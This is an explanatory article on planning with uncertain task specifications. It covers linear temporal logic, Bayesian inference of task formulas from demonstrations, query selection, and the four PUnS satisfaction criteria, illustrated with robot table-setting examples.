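# Planning when the goal is uncertain: policies for a belief over task specifications

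## Background: tasks as formulas, and a belief over them

Planning with an uncertain goal means choosing what to do when the task can be interpreted in more than one way. In a common example, a robot watches a person set a dinner table several times, and each time the person puts the plates down before the cutlery. This order may be a rule, or it may be a coincidence because the plates happened to be nearer. The robot can't tell which from the demonstrations. The difference matters when the forks are ready but a plate is still in the dishwasher. If the order is a rule, the robot should wait for the plate; otherwise, waiting wastes time.

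*Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) turns this situation into a planning problem. Earlier researchers had trained agents on tasks written as logical formulas, but they mostly relied on the user to supply the correct one. In PUnS the input is a set of candidate formulas, each with a probability of being the intended one, and the output is a policy that performs well across the whole set. The paper appeared in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* in 2020. Matheson (2020), in *Showing robots how to do your chores*, quotes its first author, Ankit Shah, describing the robot as "hedging its bets" about the task.

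### States, actions and policies

The usual model of acting in steps is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R, which assigns a number to each state. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) uses a small table with a fork, a bowl and a plate. A state records which of the three objects are in their correct places, so there are 2³ = 8 states, and an action is the choice of which object to place next. The transition function accounts for the gripper slipping. The PUnS paper simulates a larger table with eight objects, and so 256 states, where an attempt to place an object succeeds with probability 0.8.

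A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy maps each state to one action, so at an empty table it might always pick the plate. A stochastic policy gives each action a probability in each state, so at the same table it might pick the plate with probability 0.7 and the fork with probability 0.3. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) also defines policies with memory, which take the whole sequence of past states and actions as input. With an ordinary reward function, the planner looks for the policy with the highest expected return, E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. When a formula φ replaces the reward, the planner looks for the policy most likely to make φ true.

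### Tasks as formulas

To apply a formula to a robot's behaviour one needs a vocabulary of simple facts. A Boolean proposition is a statement that is either true or false at a given moment, such as *Plate*, "the plate is in its place". A labelling function maps each state of the world to the set of propositions that are true in it. On the toy table this is trivial, since the state already lists the objects in place. On a real robot the state consists of joint angles and camera images, and the labelling function has to turn those into *Plate* or not-*Plate*. An execution, or trace, is the resulting sequence of sets, one for each step. A robot that lays the plate and then the bowl produces the execution

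∅, {Plate}, {Plate, Bowl}.

Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 as a language for describing properties of such sequences. It adds a few temporal operators to the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then). The definitions below follow *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026).

| Operator | True at step i if | At the dinner table |
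|---|---|---|
| X φ, "next" | φ is true at step i + 1 | G(Plate → X Bowl): whenever the plate is in place, the bowl is in place one step later |
| F φ, "eventually" | φ is true at step i or at some later step | F Bowl: at some point the bowl is in place |
| G φ, "always" | φ is true at step i and at every later step | G ¬Fork: the fork never goes on the table |
| φ U ψ, "until" | ψ is true at some step j ≥ i, and φ is true at every step from i up to, but not including, j | ¬Bowl U Plate: no bowl before the plate |

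An execution satisfies a formula if the formula is true at its first step. "Until" is stronger here than in everyday English, because the right-hand side has to come true in the end. If the robot never places anything, it violates ¬Bowl U Plate, although no bowl ever came too early. (The PUnS paper words the definition a little differently and has the left-hand side still true at the moment when the right-hand side becomes true. For a robot that starts from an empty table and moves one object at a time, the two versions of the plate rule agree.)

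A specification is a formula that is true of a task's acceptable executions and false of all others. It usually joins several clauses. For example, G ¬Fork ∧ F Bowl ∧ (¬Bowl U Plate) means that the fork is never placed, the bowl is eventually placed, and the plate is placed before the bowl.

The standard definitions concern infinite sequences, but setting a table comes to an end. One remedy is LTLf, a variant of the logic for finite executions, which *Do It for HER* (2026) uses to specify rewards. Shah and colleagues keep ordinary LTL but allow only formulas that combine a "safe" part with a "co-safe" part. If a safe formula is violated, a finite execution is enough to show it. For example, one fork on the table violates G ¬Fork. A finite execution is also enough to show that a co-safe formula is satisfied, as when a correctly placed bowl satisfies F Bowl.

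### Why "plate before bowl" needs memory

Compare two ways of arriving at the same table:

- ∅, {Plate}, {Plate, Bowl}
- ∅, {Bowl}, {Plate, Bowl}

The execution that begins with the plate satisfies ¬Bowl U Plate and the one that begins with the bowl violates it, yet both end in the same state. A reward function that depends only on the current state, as in an MDP, must give both finished tables the same reward. Rewarding the right order requires a non-Markov reward, which is a function (S × A)* → ℝ from whole histories of states and actions to numbers. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove made the general point in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996): people often want to reward behaviour that extends over time, and a Markov reward is a poor fit for this.

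A designer could handle this small case by penalizing the state "bowl but no plate", but that works only if objects stay where the robot puts them. If the robot may lift the plate again to wipe under it, it can reach that state without having broken the rule and still be penalized.

The more general fix is to add the missing history to the state. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that should make coffee when somebody has asked for it. If the state doesn't record the request, the robot may learn to make coffee always or never, depending on how often people ask and how much a cup costs to make. Adding a variable that records whether an order is still waiting to be served solves this. For the table, one extra bit recording whether the bowl was placed before the plate would be enough. The bit is needed for scoring, but a policy without memory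 can still obey the rule by placing the plate whenever it is missing and the bowl otherwise.

### Uncertainty about the goal, the dynamics and the sensors

Most of the literature on planning under uncertainty takes the goal as given. In Stanford HAI's interview *Designing Decision-Making Algorithms in an Uncertain World* (2022), Mykel Kochenderfer, co-author of a textbook on the subject, lists uncertainty about the effects of one's own actions, the state of the environment, how others will respond, and the model of how the world works, but not about what the agent should be trying to achieve.

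Uncertainty about the dynamics is uncertainty about what an action will do. If the gripper drops one object in five, the MDP's transition probabilities account for it. If the planner is also unsure of those probabilities, it can use the models Badings and colleagues describe. These replace each probability with an interval, and the planner prepares for the worst value in it. In either case, the robot has one fixed formula to satisfy.

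An agent with unreliable sensors is uncertain about what is currently true. The standard model is the partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent receives noisy or incomplete observations and keeps a probability distribution over the states it may be in. This distribution is also called a belief, but it is about the state of the world, and the task is known. The labelling function can also be noisy. In *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022), a mining agent has to dig up gold and carry it to a depot, but it cannot reliably tell gold from cheaper minerals. If it mistakes a worthless stone for gold, it heads for the depot and fails, so a careful agent digs in more places before it leaves. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac and Nodari (2026) also learn the reward structure itself from histories in which some propositions may be wrong.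 PUnS instead assumes that the labelling function is known and reliable, and that the agent is uncertain about the formula.

The phrase "goal uncertainty" sometimes refers to uncertainty about where a goal is located. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with Goal Uncertainty* (Saisubramanian, Wray and colleagues, 2018) studies a rescue robot that has to reach victims in a building without knowing which rooms they are in. *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* (Taheri and Aksaray, 2025) considers a robot that must go to region 1 and then to region 2, with only probabilistic knowledge of where the regions lie. In both problems the robot knows its task, so it can resolve the uncertainty by going to look. By contrast, a robot setting a dinner table can't find out by looking whether placing the plates first was a rule, because only the person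 who gave the task can settle that.

In the terms used by Badings and colleagues, the doubt about the rule is epistemic because it comes from missing knowledge and more information would reduce it. The randomness of a slipping gripper is aleatoric because it remains however much the robot learns. Their survey also covers a model in which a finite set of MDPs share their states and actions but have different transition functions. An uncertain specification gives a similar set of MDPs, except that they share their dynamics and each candidate specification has a different reward.

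### A belief over specifications

A belief over specifications is a probability distribution over a finite set of candidate formulas φ₁, …, φₙ, where P(φᵢ) is the probability that φᵢ is the specification the person had in mind. These probabilities can come from demonstrations, instructions or answers to questions.

The definition assumes that exactly one candidate formula is the intended one and that this formula is in the set. A belief of 0.7 and 0.3 therefore expresses uncertainty about which formula is intended, not a person's desire for 70% of one thing and 30% of another. A formula outside the set has probability zero and no influence on the plan. The assumption of a single intended formula is sometimes doubtful. Shah and colleagues also consider two culinary experts who disagree about how to lay a table, where it is less clear that one formula is correct. The numbers then look more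 like weights for the experts than probabilities of being right.

For the table with a fork, a bowl and a plate, Shah and colleagues give this belief:

- φ₁ = G ¬Fork ∧ F Bowl ∧ (¬Bowl U Plate), with probability 0.3
- φ₂ = G ¬Fork ∧ F Bowl, with probability 0.7

φ₁ is φ₂ with the plate rule added, so every execution that satisfies φ₁ also satisfies φ₂. (Their text has the implication the wrong way round.) A robot that lays the plate, then the bowl, and leaves the fork alone is right under both formulas.

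Ambiguous language can produce the same pattern. Some of the written requirements that the system *LTLGuard* (2026) translates into LTL have several plausible translations that are not logically equivalent. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) starts from the command "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". The words "while avoiding A" may apply to the trip to C alone or to the whole command. The method keeps both readings as formulas of signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for continuous quantities and explicit deadlines, and gives each a plausibility score. Dividing each score by the sum of the scores gives a belief. Here too, a robot can satisfy both readings, by avoiding A altogether and reaching B or C within 10 seconds.

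The harder case is a belief whose candidates exclude one another. Suppose somebody tells the robot to set the table "in the usual order", and all that is in doubt is which object goes down first. With a plate, a fork and a glass, there are three readings:

| Reading | Formula | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A: the plate goes first | (¬Fork ∧ ¬Glass) U Plate | 0.8 |
| B: the fork goes first | (¬Plate ∧ ¬Glass) U Fork | 0.15 |
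| C: the glass goes first | (¬Plate ∧ ¬Fork) U Glass | 0.05 |

The table starts empty, the robot moves one object at a time, and every placement succeeds. Only one object can be placed first, so no execution satisfies more than one of the three formulas. Removing that object later doesn't change which one was placed first. If the robot knew which formula the person meant, it could satisfy it every time. Shah and colleagues use the same three probabilities in a synthetic test of PUnS, with places to visit instead of objects to lay. In that test, the two less likely formulas can be satisfied together, but neither is compatible with the formula that has probability 0.8.

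## Where the belief comes from, and how questions narrow it

In the example of the fork, the bowl and the plate, Shah and colleagues simply chose the probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. A working robot has to derive such probabilities from what people do and say. In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018), Shah, Kamath and colleagues derive them from recorded executions of the task, assuming that every execution is acceptable. Their method, Bayesian specification inference, assigns a probability to each of many candidate formulas.

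### From demonstrations to probabilities

There are infinitely many LTL formulas, so the learner needs a restricted set of candidates. Shah and colleagues build every candidate from clauses of three types, joined by "and":

- **Global:** G τ. Something is true throughout, for example that the person's hands stay clear of the centrepiece.
- **Eventual:** π → F ω. If an object is needed (π), it is in its place at some point (ω).
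- **Ordering:** π₁ → (¬ω₂ U ω₁). If object 1 is needed, object 2 stays off the table until object 1 is in place.

The designer supplies the propositions, and the learner must determine which clauses belong to the task. The conditions π account for differences between meals. For example, a soup bowl is needed only when the meal includes soup.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a candidate φ after a set of demonstrations D:

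P(φ | D) = P(φ) P(D | φ) / Σ P(φ′) P(D | φ′)

The sum runs over all candidates φ′. P(φ) is the prior, the probability of φ before any demonstrations. P(D | φ) is the likelihood, the probability of the demonstrations D if φ is the intended formula.

The prior includes each possible global or eventual clause in the formula independently with probability 0.8. Shah and colleagues tried three versions of the prior for the ordering clauses. The strictest puts all the objects into a single sequence. A looser one splits them into several sequences with no order between them, so the plates may have to go down in order while the cutlery can go down at any time. The loosest arranges the objects in trees, where each object must come before everything that branches off below it.

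The true likelihood depends on the person's habits and the physics of the table, which the learner doesn't know. Shah and colleagues replace it with a count. The N clauses of a formula can be true or false in 2ᴺ combinations, which they treat as equally likely. Only one combination makes every clause true, so the formula permits 1/2ᴺ of what could happen. If it is the intended formula, all of the person's demonstrations fall within that share, so each execution that satisfies it gets a weight of 2ᴺ. An execution that violates it gets a small weight ε, which the paper sets so that one violation cancels the evidence of four demonstrations that fit.

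The idea comes from the "size principle" in the psychology of concept learning. If someone gives a robin, a wren and a sparrow as examples of a category, "bird" is a better guess than "animal", although all three are animals.

A learner that sees only acceptable executions needs some preference for stricter formulas, because a formula that permits nearly everything fits every demonstration. Shah and colleagues tested this in a simulation where an agent visited four points in a fixed order and avoided five threats. When they gave equal weight to every formula that a demonstration satisfied, more of the probability went to short formulas that excluded little. Weighting formulas by their number of clauses recovered the full rule better.

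With eight pieces of tableware and one centrepiece, there are 2 × 2⁸ × 8!, or about 20.6 million, candidate formulas even under the strictest prior. Instead of scoring them all, Shah and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a sampling method that starts from one formula, proposes a random change to it and compares the two formulas' scores, where a score is prior times likelihood. The sampler always moves to a formula with a higher score and sometimes to one with a lower score, less often the lower it is. After many steps, a formula's share of the samples approximates its probability. They drew 10,000 samples, which took about 10 minutes with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with fifty. The resulting belief is the list of sampled formulas with their shares.

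### How a coincidence becomes a rule

Suppose a person only wants a bowl on the table, which is the one-clause formula F Bowl. The plates in the cupboard are stacked on top of the bowls, so the person takes out a plate first, puts it down, and then fetches the bowl. No demonstration includes a fork, because nobody needs one. Every demonstration therefore also satisfies the three-clause formula G ¬Fork ∧ F Bowl ∧ (¬Bowl U Plate).

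Each demonstration gives the long formula a weight of 2³ = 8 and the short one a weight of 2¹ = 2, so the odds shift by a factor of 4 towards the long formula. Shah and colleagues assume that demonstrations are independent, so these factors multiply, and five demonstrations shift the odds by a factor of 4⁵ = 1,024. If the robot began with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the short formula, they are now about 10 to 1 in favour of the long one.

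But these are hardly five separate pieces of evidence. The plate came first every time because of how the cupboard was arranged, so the fifth demonstration adds almost nothing to the first. If the robot counted all five as one observation, the odds would shift by a factor of 4 and it would still favour the short formula by 25 to 1. More demonstrations from the same cupboard can't correct the mistake, so the person would have to move the bowls and demonstrate again.

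Shah and colleagues saw something similar in real data, 71 motion-capture demonstrations of table setting with different selections from eight pieces. The true specification prescribed an order only for the dinner plate, the small plate and the bowl, which were stacked. The learner inferred the right formula in every test with the prior that allows separate sequences. With the tree prior and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula also wrongly required the fork to go down before the spoon, although four of the demonstrations broke that rule.

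The clause count also exaggerates the evidence for a strict order. A strict sequence of five objects has an ordering clause for each of its ten pairs, so the method treats it as one possibility in 2¹⁰ = 1,024. But if all five objects are needed every time, several of these clauses are redundant. For example, if the plate precedes the bowl and the bowl precedes the glass, the plate must precede the glass. Five objects can be placed in 120 orders, and the strict sequence permits one of them. Each demonstration therefore counts about eight and a half times too much toward the strict sequence, compared with the possibility that the person has no rule and picks any order with equal probability. This error also multiplies with each demonstration.

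Shah and colleagues note that superfluous ordering rules over-constrain a task without causing incorrect behaviour. This holds for a rule that the fork must be placed before the spoon, as long as both are at hand. If the fork is still in the dishwasher, the rule stops the robot from placing the spoon.

### Experts who disagree and sentences with two readings

Questions can't narrow a belief that represents the preferences of several people, such as the culinary experts Shah and colleagues mention. If three of four experts want the plate first and the fourth wants the fork first, the weights stay at 0.75 and 0.25 because the experts' preferences really do differ.

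It would also be wrong to pool the experts' demonstrations and run Bayesian specification inference on them. If half of the demonstrations begin with the plate and half with the fork, the rules "plate first" and "fork first" each conflict with half of the data. The learner will tend to conclude that the order doesn't matter, which none of the experts believes.

For the ambiguous command to reach B or C "while avoiding A", Fushimi and colleagues obtain a probability of 0.68 for the reading in which only the trip to C has to avoid A, and 0.32 for the other. The numbers come from a parser, a program that works out how the words of a sentence group into phrases. The method keeps up to 40 analyses instead of only the best one, and turns each into a formula using fixed templates. For example, "reach B" becomes "eventually B". Different analyses often lead to the same formula, in which case the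 method adds their scores.

Fushimi and colleagues tried this on 12 sentences. Seven had a single reading, and the method returned a single formula for each. The other five had between two and five readings, 14 in all, and the method recovered all 14. ChatGPT found 11 of them, though the result might change with a different prompt. The test was small, and the templates cover only reaching, avoiding and sequencing.

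The probabilities are less trustworthy than the list of readings. A parser's scores rank analyses of the sentence, and the top-ranked analysis may not be what the speaker means. For a command to reach B and then C "while avoiding A", with a time limit for each, the method gives a probability of 0.99 to the reading that lets the robot cross A on its way to B. If A is a wet floor, the speaker probably didn't mean that. Here too, a robot that stays out of A from the start satisfies both readings. Fushimi and colleagues also suggest showing the user a trajectory for each formula, so the user can pick the intended one before the robot moves.

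Other recent methods deal with uncertainty during learning or translation and then return a single formula. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) translates a command into LTL one symbol at a time. At each step it queries the language model GPT-4o ten times, records how often each answer comes up, and keeps the answers whose frequency exceeds a threshold. If only one is left, that answer becomes the next symbol of the formula. If several are left, the method queries a second model, DeepSeek v3, in the same way and keeps the answers that both models support. The user chooses only if more than one answer still remains.

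The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique for turning a model's confidence scores into sets of answers with a guaranteed error rate. Sundarsingh and colleagues take 200 commands with known translations and record, for each command, the lowest frequency that either model gave to a correct symbol. They then set the threshold low enough to keep the correct symbols in, say, 99% of new commands. The guarantee holds if the new commands come from the same distribution and the user picks the right option whenever it is offered. In tests with a target of 99%, 99.24% of the translations were correct, and the user had to help with 4% of the commands, compared with 36.5% without the second model.

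A translation is "correct" here if it agrees with the formula in the dataset. In one command, the robot must avoid a region until it reaches a certain street "while delivering" a pass. The robot may be free to deliver the pass at any time, or it may have to reach the street first. Sundarsingh and colleagues acknowledge both readings but count one as correct and the other as an error. The method measures uncertainty about the next symbol of the translation, so if both models consistently produce the same reading, the user never learns of the other.

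In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) address faulty recordings, where a sensor may have missed, for example, the moment a plate was set down. For each recorded execution, they consider all executions that differ from it in at most k truth values. They then look for a short formula that fits at least one version of nearly every recording, so the output is again a single formula.

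In one test, the true rule was that if a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on one step later. In three of four variants, the method returned G(AC → Occupied), which allows the air conditioning to be on only when the room is occupied. This formula reverses the rule's implication and leaves out the temperature. A modified version of an earlier method returned a different formula from the same data in two of those three variants. A planner given only one of these formulas can't account for the other. Fahim and colleagues call their results preliminary.

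### Letting the teacher judge

Correct demonstrations show what is allowed, so to find out whether the plate rule is real, somebody has to break it and see whether the teacher objects. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, the robot runs this test itself by performing the task, and the teacher judges whether the result was acceptable.

The robot chooses the execution whose acceptability it is least sure of. The probability that an execution is acceptable is the sum of the probabilities of the formulas it satisfies. For example, if the belief assigns 0.3 to φ₁, which includes the plate rule, and 0.7 to φ₂, which doesn't, then an execution that satisfies only φ₂ has a 0.7 probability of being acceptable.

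| The robot lays | φ₁ (0.3) | φ₂ (0.7) | Probability that it is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| the plate, then the bowl | satisfied | satisfied | 1 |
| only the bowl | violated | satisfied | 0.7 |
| the fork | violated | violated | 0 |

The robot picks the execution whose probability is closest to 0.5, so it lays only the bowl. If the teacher accepts this, φ₂ becomes the likely formula, and if the teacher objects, φ₁ does. A robot that only plans for its current belief lays the plate and then the bowl every time, so the teacher has nothing to object to and the robot never learns that the plate was unnecessary.

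This strategy, called uncertainty sampling, also selects the most informative question if the teacher never errs. A yes-or-no answer with probability p of "yes" carries on average −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information, which is largest at p = 0.5. To carry out the chosen execution, the robot plans with a temporary reward of 1 for ending in the state it wants to ask about, 0 along the way, and −1 for straying.

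The learner also needs a likelihood for executions that the teacher rejects. Shah and colleagues extend the counting argument. A formula with N clauses is violated by 2ᴺ − 1 of the 2ᴺ combinations, so a rejected execution that violates it gets a weight of 2ᴺ/(2ᴺ − 1). If the teacher rejects an execution that satisfies the formula, the formula gets only the small weight ε. (Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2023) later published an extended version of the 2018 model that also learns from both positive and negative examples.) For the long and the short formula from the cupboard example, the odds change as follows:

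| Evidence | Factor in favour of the long formula |
|---|---|
| The teacher demonstrates an execution that satisfies both | 4 |
| The teacher accepts an execution that satisfies only the short formula | ε/2 |
| The teacher rejects an execution that satisfies only the short formula | 8/(7ε) |
| The teacher rejects an execution that violates both | 4/7 |

A single answer can therefore outweigh many demonstrations. Suppose ε is 0.0001 and the five demonstrations have brought the odds to 1,024 to 1 in favour of the long formula. If the robot then lays only the bowl and the teacher accepts it, the odds become about 20 to 1 in favour of the short formula.

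One answer can shift the belief this much only because Shah and colleagues assume that the teacher's judgement is perfect. A distracted teacher who sees a bowl and says "fine" would eliminate a real rule just as quickly. If teachers misjudge one execution in twenty, a "yes" should shift the odds by a factor of only 0.95/0.05 = 19. The long formula would still be favoured by 54 to 1, and overturning it would take three such answers in total, if the teacher's mistakes are independent.

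Shah and colleagues tested the queries in a simulation with up to five points to visit and five threats to avoid. In each run they drew a true formula at random and gave the learner two demonstrations, then one to six further executions. These were either queries chosen by uncertainty sampling, random action sequences that the teacher judged, or additional correct demonstrations. They did 200 runs for each number of further executions. To compare a belief with the truth, they divided the number of clauses that each candidate formula shares with the true formula by the number that occur in either, and averaged this similarity over the belief.

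The chosen queries produced beliefs that were more similar to the true formula than those from random actions or demonstrations alone, and the advantage grew with the number of executions. Random actions reduced the learner's uncertainty more slowly. Demonstrations alone reduced it about as much as the chosen queries did, but left the learner confident in less accurate beliefs. Shah and colleagues suggest that repeated identical demonstrations may be the cause, as in the cupboard problem. The conditions favoured learning in one respect, because the true formulas came from the same prior that the learner used, so the right answer was always among the candidates.

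They also ran a study in which people taught a robot arm to move a dinner plate, a small plate, a bowl, a fork and a knife from one table to another. In Task 1, all five had to end up on the second table, with the dinner plate, the small plate and the bowl going down in that order. In Task 2, the dinner plate had to go down before the bowl, the fork and the knife were optional, and the small plate was forbidden. Each participant gave two demonstrations, judged three queries, and then watched the robot lay the table three times. Fifteen people took part in person, all with Task 1. After the pandemic stopped laboratory visits, twelve more took part by video link, six with each task.

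None of the 27 participants saw the robot lay the table incorrectly in the test runs. The paper's introduction reports an average similarity of 0.86 between the final belief and the true formula, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 0.92. Its results section reports a median of 0.83 (0.73 to 0.94), with 0.87 for Task 1 and 0.78 for Task 2. Task 2 had only six participants, so its interval is wide, from 0.59 to 0.99.

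The most probable formula was exactly right for 14 of the 21 people who taught Task 1 and for 2 of the 6 who taught Task 2. In the other 11 cases, the robot's best guess was wrong, but it still laid the table correctly every time. This is possible because an unnecessary rule doesn't make the table wrong as long as the robot can obey it, and because the robot planned for its whole belief, not only its best guess. Correct test runs are therefore weak evidence that a robot has learned the right formula. Nobody in the study taught with random queries or with demonstrations alone, so the evidence that the choice of query matters comes from the simulation.

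### When a question is worth its price

A query is an execution that may well be wrong, and someone has to watch it. Whether a query is worthwhile depends on how the candidate specifications relate to one another.

In the earlier request to set the table "in the usual order", the probability of going first is 0.8 for the plate, 0.15 for the fork and 0.05 for the glass. If the robot acts at once, it puts the plate first and is right with probability 0.8. If it can lay one trial table and hear the teacher's verdict, it tries putting the plate first, because 0.8 is the closest of the three probabilities to 0.5. After a "yes", it knows the plate goes first. After a "no", the probabilities are 0.75 for the fork and 0.25 for the glass, so it puts the fork first. Its overall chance of being right is now 0.8 + 0.15 = 0.95. A second trial, which it needs only after a "no", raises this to 1. The first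 question adds 15 percentage points and the option of a second adds 5, so whether the robot asks twice, once or not at all might depend on how patient or busy the teacher is.

With φ₁ and φ₂, asking can't make the robot more likely to succeed, because laying the plate and then the bowl satisfies both. An answer can at most let the robot skip an unnecessary plate. That may matter little for one dinner, but a good deal if the robot lays the same table every evening.

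The user study fixed the number of questions at three, regardless of what the robot had already learned. Sundarsingh and colleagues let the number vary, since the user has to help only when both models leave several options open. Their rule accounts for how often translations may fail but not for how bad a particular mistake would be, so it applies the same threshold to a command about a wet floor as to one about where to take a photo.

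### When the right formula is not among the candidates

Bayes' rule divides each candidate's score by the total for all candidates. The probabilities therefore add up to 1 even if every candidate is wrong, and a robot can become almost certain of a formula that nobody intended.

Shah and colleagues simulated a case like this. The agent had to visit points 1, 3 and 5 in that order, and points 2 and 4 at any time. The strictest prior can't express this, because it puts all five points in a single sequence. Shah and colleagues knew the true formula, so they used the other two priors. With ten or more demonstrations, the true formula was among the five most probable. A designer who doesn't know the true formula in advance may well choose the wrong prior.

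All three priors also share the template, which has no "or" between clauses. Suppose the guests need either a fork or a spoon. If the person always lays forks, the robot learns that a fork is required, which is a problem only if the forks run out. If the person alternates, half of the demonstrations violate F Fork and the other half violate F Spoon, so the learner drops both clauses, and the robot may lay a table with no cutlery. Planning for the whole belief doesn't prevent this, because no candidate with a noticeable probability requires cutlery.

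Uncertainty sampling doesn't help here either. The robot's candidate specifications all allow a table without cutlery, so it has no reason to set such a table and ask about it. It discovers the mistake only if it happens to leave out the cutlery and the teacher objects.

If the teacher is reliable and every likely candidate conflicts with at least one demonstration or judgement, the true formula is not among those candidates. Such conflicts are easy to overlook because the small weight ε lets the least bad candidate come out as the most probable. In the dinner-table data, the most probable formula under the tree prior conflicted with four of the 71 demonstrations, and examining those four would have revealed the rule about the fork and the spoon. Checking for conflicts does not work when the surviving formula is too permissive, as with the missing cutlery. Such a formula fits every correct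 demonstration, so only a rejected execution can reveal the error.

ConformalNL2LTL gives the user a more direct safeguard. If none of the options is correct, the user stops the translation, and the robot receives no formula.

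## What counts as satisfying a belief

An execution either satisfies a formula or violates it. When a belief contains several formulas, the same execution may satisfy some and violate others, and the logic doesn't define whether that execution satisfies the belief. Shah and colleagues propose four criteria for deciding this. They later define an instance of PUnS as an environment, a belief and one of the four criteria.

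### The four criteria

All four use the same score for a single formula. Let s(φ) be 1 if the execution satisfies φ and −1 if it doesn't. The planner searches for executions with a high total.

| Criterion | Score of an execution |
|---|---|
| Most likely | s(φ*), where φ* is the most probable formula |
| Maximum coverage | Σ s(φ), over all candidates |
| Expected satisfaction | Σ P(φ) s(φ), over all candidates |
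| Chance constrained | Σ P(φ) s(φ), over the most probable candidates only |

Shah and colleagues call expected satisfaction "minimum regret". For the chance-constrained criterion, the user sets a risk level δ. The planner selects formulas in order of decreasing probability until their probabilities add up to at least 1 − δ, and ignores the rest.

On the small table, φ₁ (with the plate rule) has probability 0.3 and φ₂ (without it) has 0.7. Under expected satisfaction, laying the plate and then the bowl scores 1, laying only the bowl scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and laying the fork scores −1. The most-likely criterion uses only φ₂, so laying only the bowl scores 1 and adding the plate doesn't raise the score. The chance-constrained criterion also drops φ₁ at δ = 0.3, but at δ = 0.1 it keeps both formulas.

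Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage when the formulas come from different experts, because the robot should then satisfy as many of them as it can. They consider expected satisfaction the natural choice for formulas inferred from demonstrations. They suggest the other two criteria to save computation when time or computing power is short and the belief consists of a few likely formulas and many unlikely ones.

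The belief they learned from 30 demonstrations of table setting contains 25 formulas, and the shortcuts ignore most of them. *Notions of Safety with Uncertain Specifications*, a workshop poster by Shah and Shah (2019), lists probabilities of 0.28, 0.23, 0.23 and 0.20, apparently for the top four. At δ = 0.1 the planner keeps these four and drops the other 21, and at δ = 0.3 it keeps three. The most-likely criterion keeps only one, which has a 72% probability of being wrong. It was wrong in this case, and the resulting policy often broke an ordering rule in the true specification.

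### The criteria in a small world

To compare the criteria, Shah and colleagues use a world with five places: a start in the centre and four corners called T0, W0, W1 and W2. The agent can try to reach any corner from anywhere else. T0 is a threat that every candidate formula forbids.

In one case, the person wants the agent to visit a certain corner, and the agent is unsure which. The formulas are G ¬T0 ∧ F W0 with probability 0.4, G ¬T0 ∧ F W1 with 0.25, and G ¬T0 ∧ F W2 with 0.35. They are compatible, since the agent can visit all three corners. The definitions give these scores:

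| The agent visits | Most likely | Maximum coverage | Expected satisfaction | Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only W0 | 1 | −1 | −0.2 | 0.05 |
| W0 and W2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| W0, W1 and W2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |

The agents that Shah and colleagues trained behaved accordingly. With maximum coverage or expected satisfaction, the agent always visited all three corners, in varying orders. With the most-likely criterion, it always visited W0 and only sometimes went on to the others. With a risk level of 0.3, the planner drops the formula for W1 because the other two have a combined probability of 0.75, so the agent always visited W0 and W2 but not always W1.

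A detour to W1 would have raised the probability of doing what the person wanted from 0.75 to 1. The chance-constrained agent gets no extra reward for taking it, even when the detour has no downside.

In another case, some of the goals conflict. One formula requires a visit to W1 and has probability 0.05, another requires a visit to W0 and has probability 0.15, and both forbid W2. The third requires a visit to W2 and has probability 0.8. (The paper prints the first two formulas identically, both with W1. Its text says that one concerns W0 and the other W1, and the poster prints two different formulas.)

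| The agent visits | Maximum coverage | Expected satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| W0 and W1, but not W2 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 0.05 + 0.15 − 0.8 = −0.6 |
| W2 | −1 − 1 + 1 = −1 | −0.05 − 0.15 + 0.8 = 0.6 |

The agent therefore goes to W0 and W1 under maximum coverage, and to W2 under expected satisfaction. If the probabilities are right, an agent using maximum coverage does the wrong thing four times out of five.

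The criteria differ less when the formulas are nested, so that every execution that satisfies a strict formula also satisfies the looser ones. If the strictest formula is also the most probable, all four criteria lead the agent to satisfy it. If the loosest is the most probable, expected satisfaction and maximum coverage still favour the strictest formula, but the most-likely criterion ignores it. The chance-constrained agent follows the strictest formula at a low risk level and may ignore it at a higher one. (The paper describes this as happening when risk tolerance decreases, which is the reverse of what its definition implies.)

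### What the scores measure

The definitions have several consequences that Shah and colleagues don't discuss. The simplest concerns expected satisfaction. Let p be the probability that an execution is acceptable, which is the total probability of the formulas it satisfies. The satisfied formulas contribute p to the score and the violated ones contribute −(1 − p), so the score is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

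If the weight on each formula is the probability that it is the intended one, maximising expected satisfaction is the same as maximising the probability of doing what the person wanted. That is a good reason to prefer this criterion when the weights are such probabilities.

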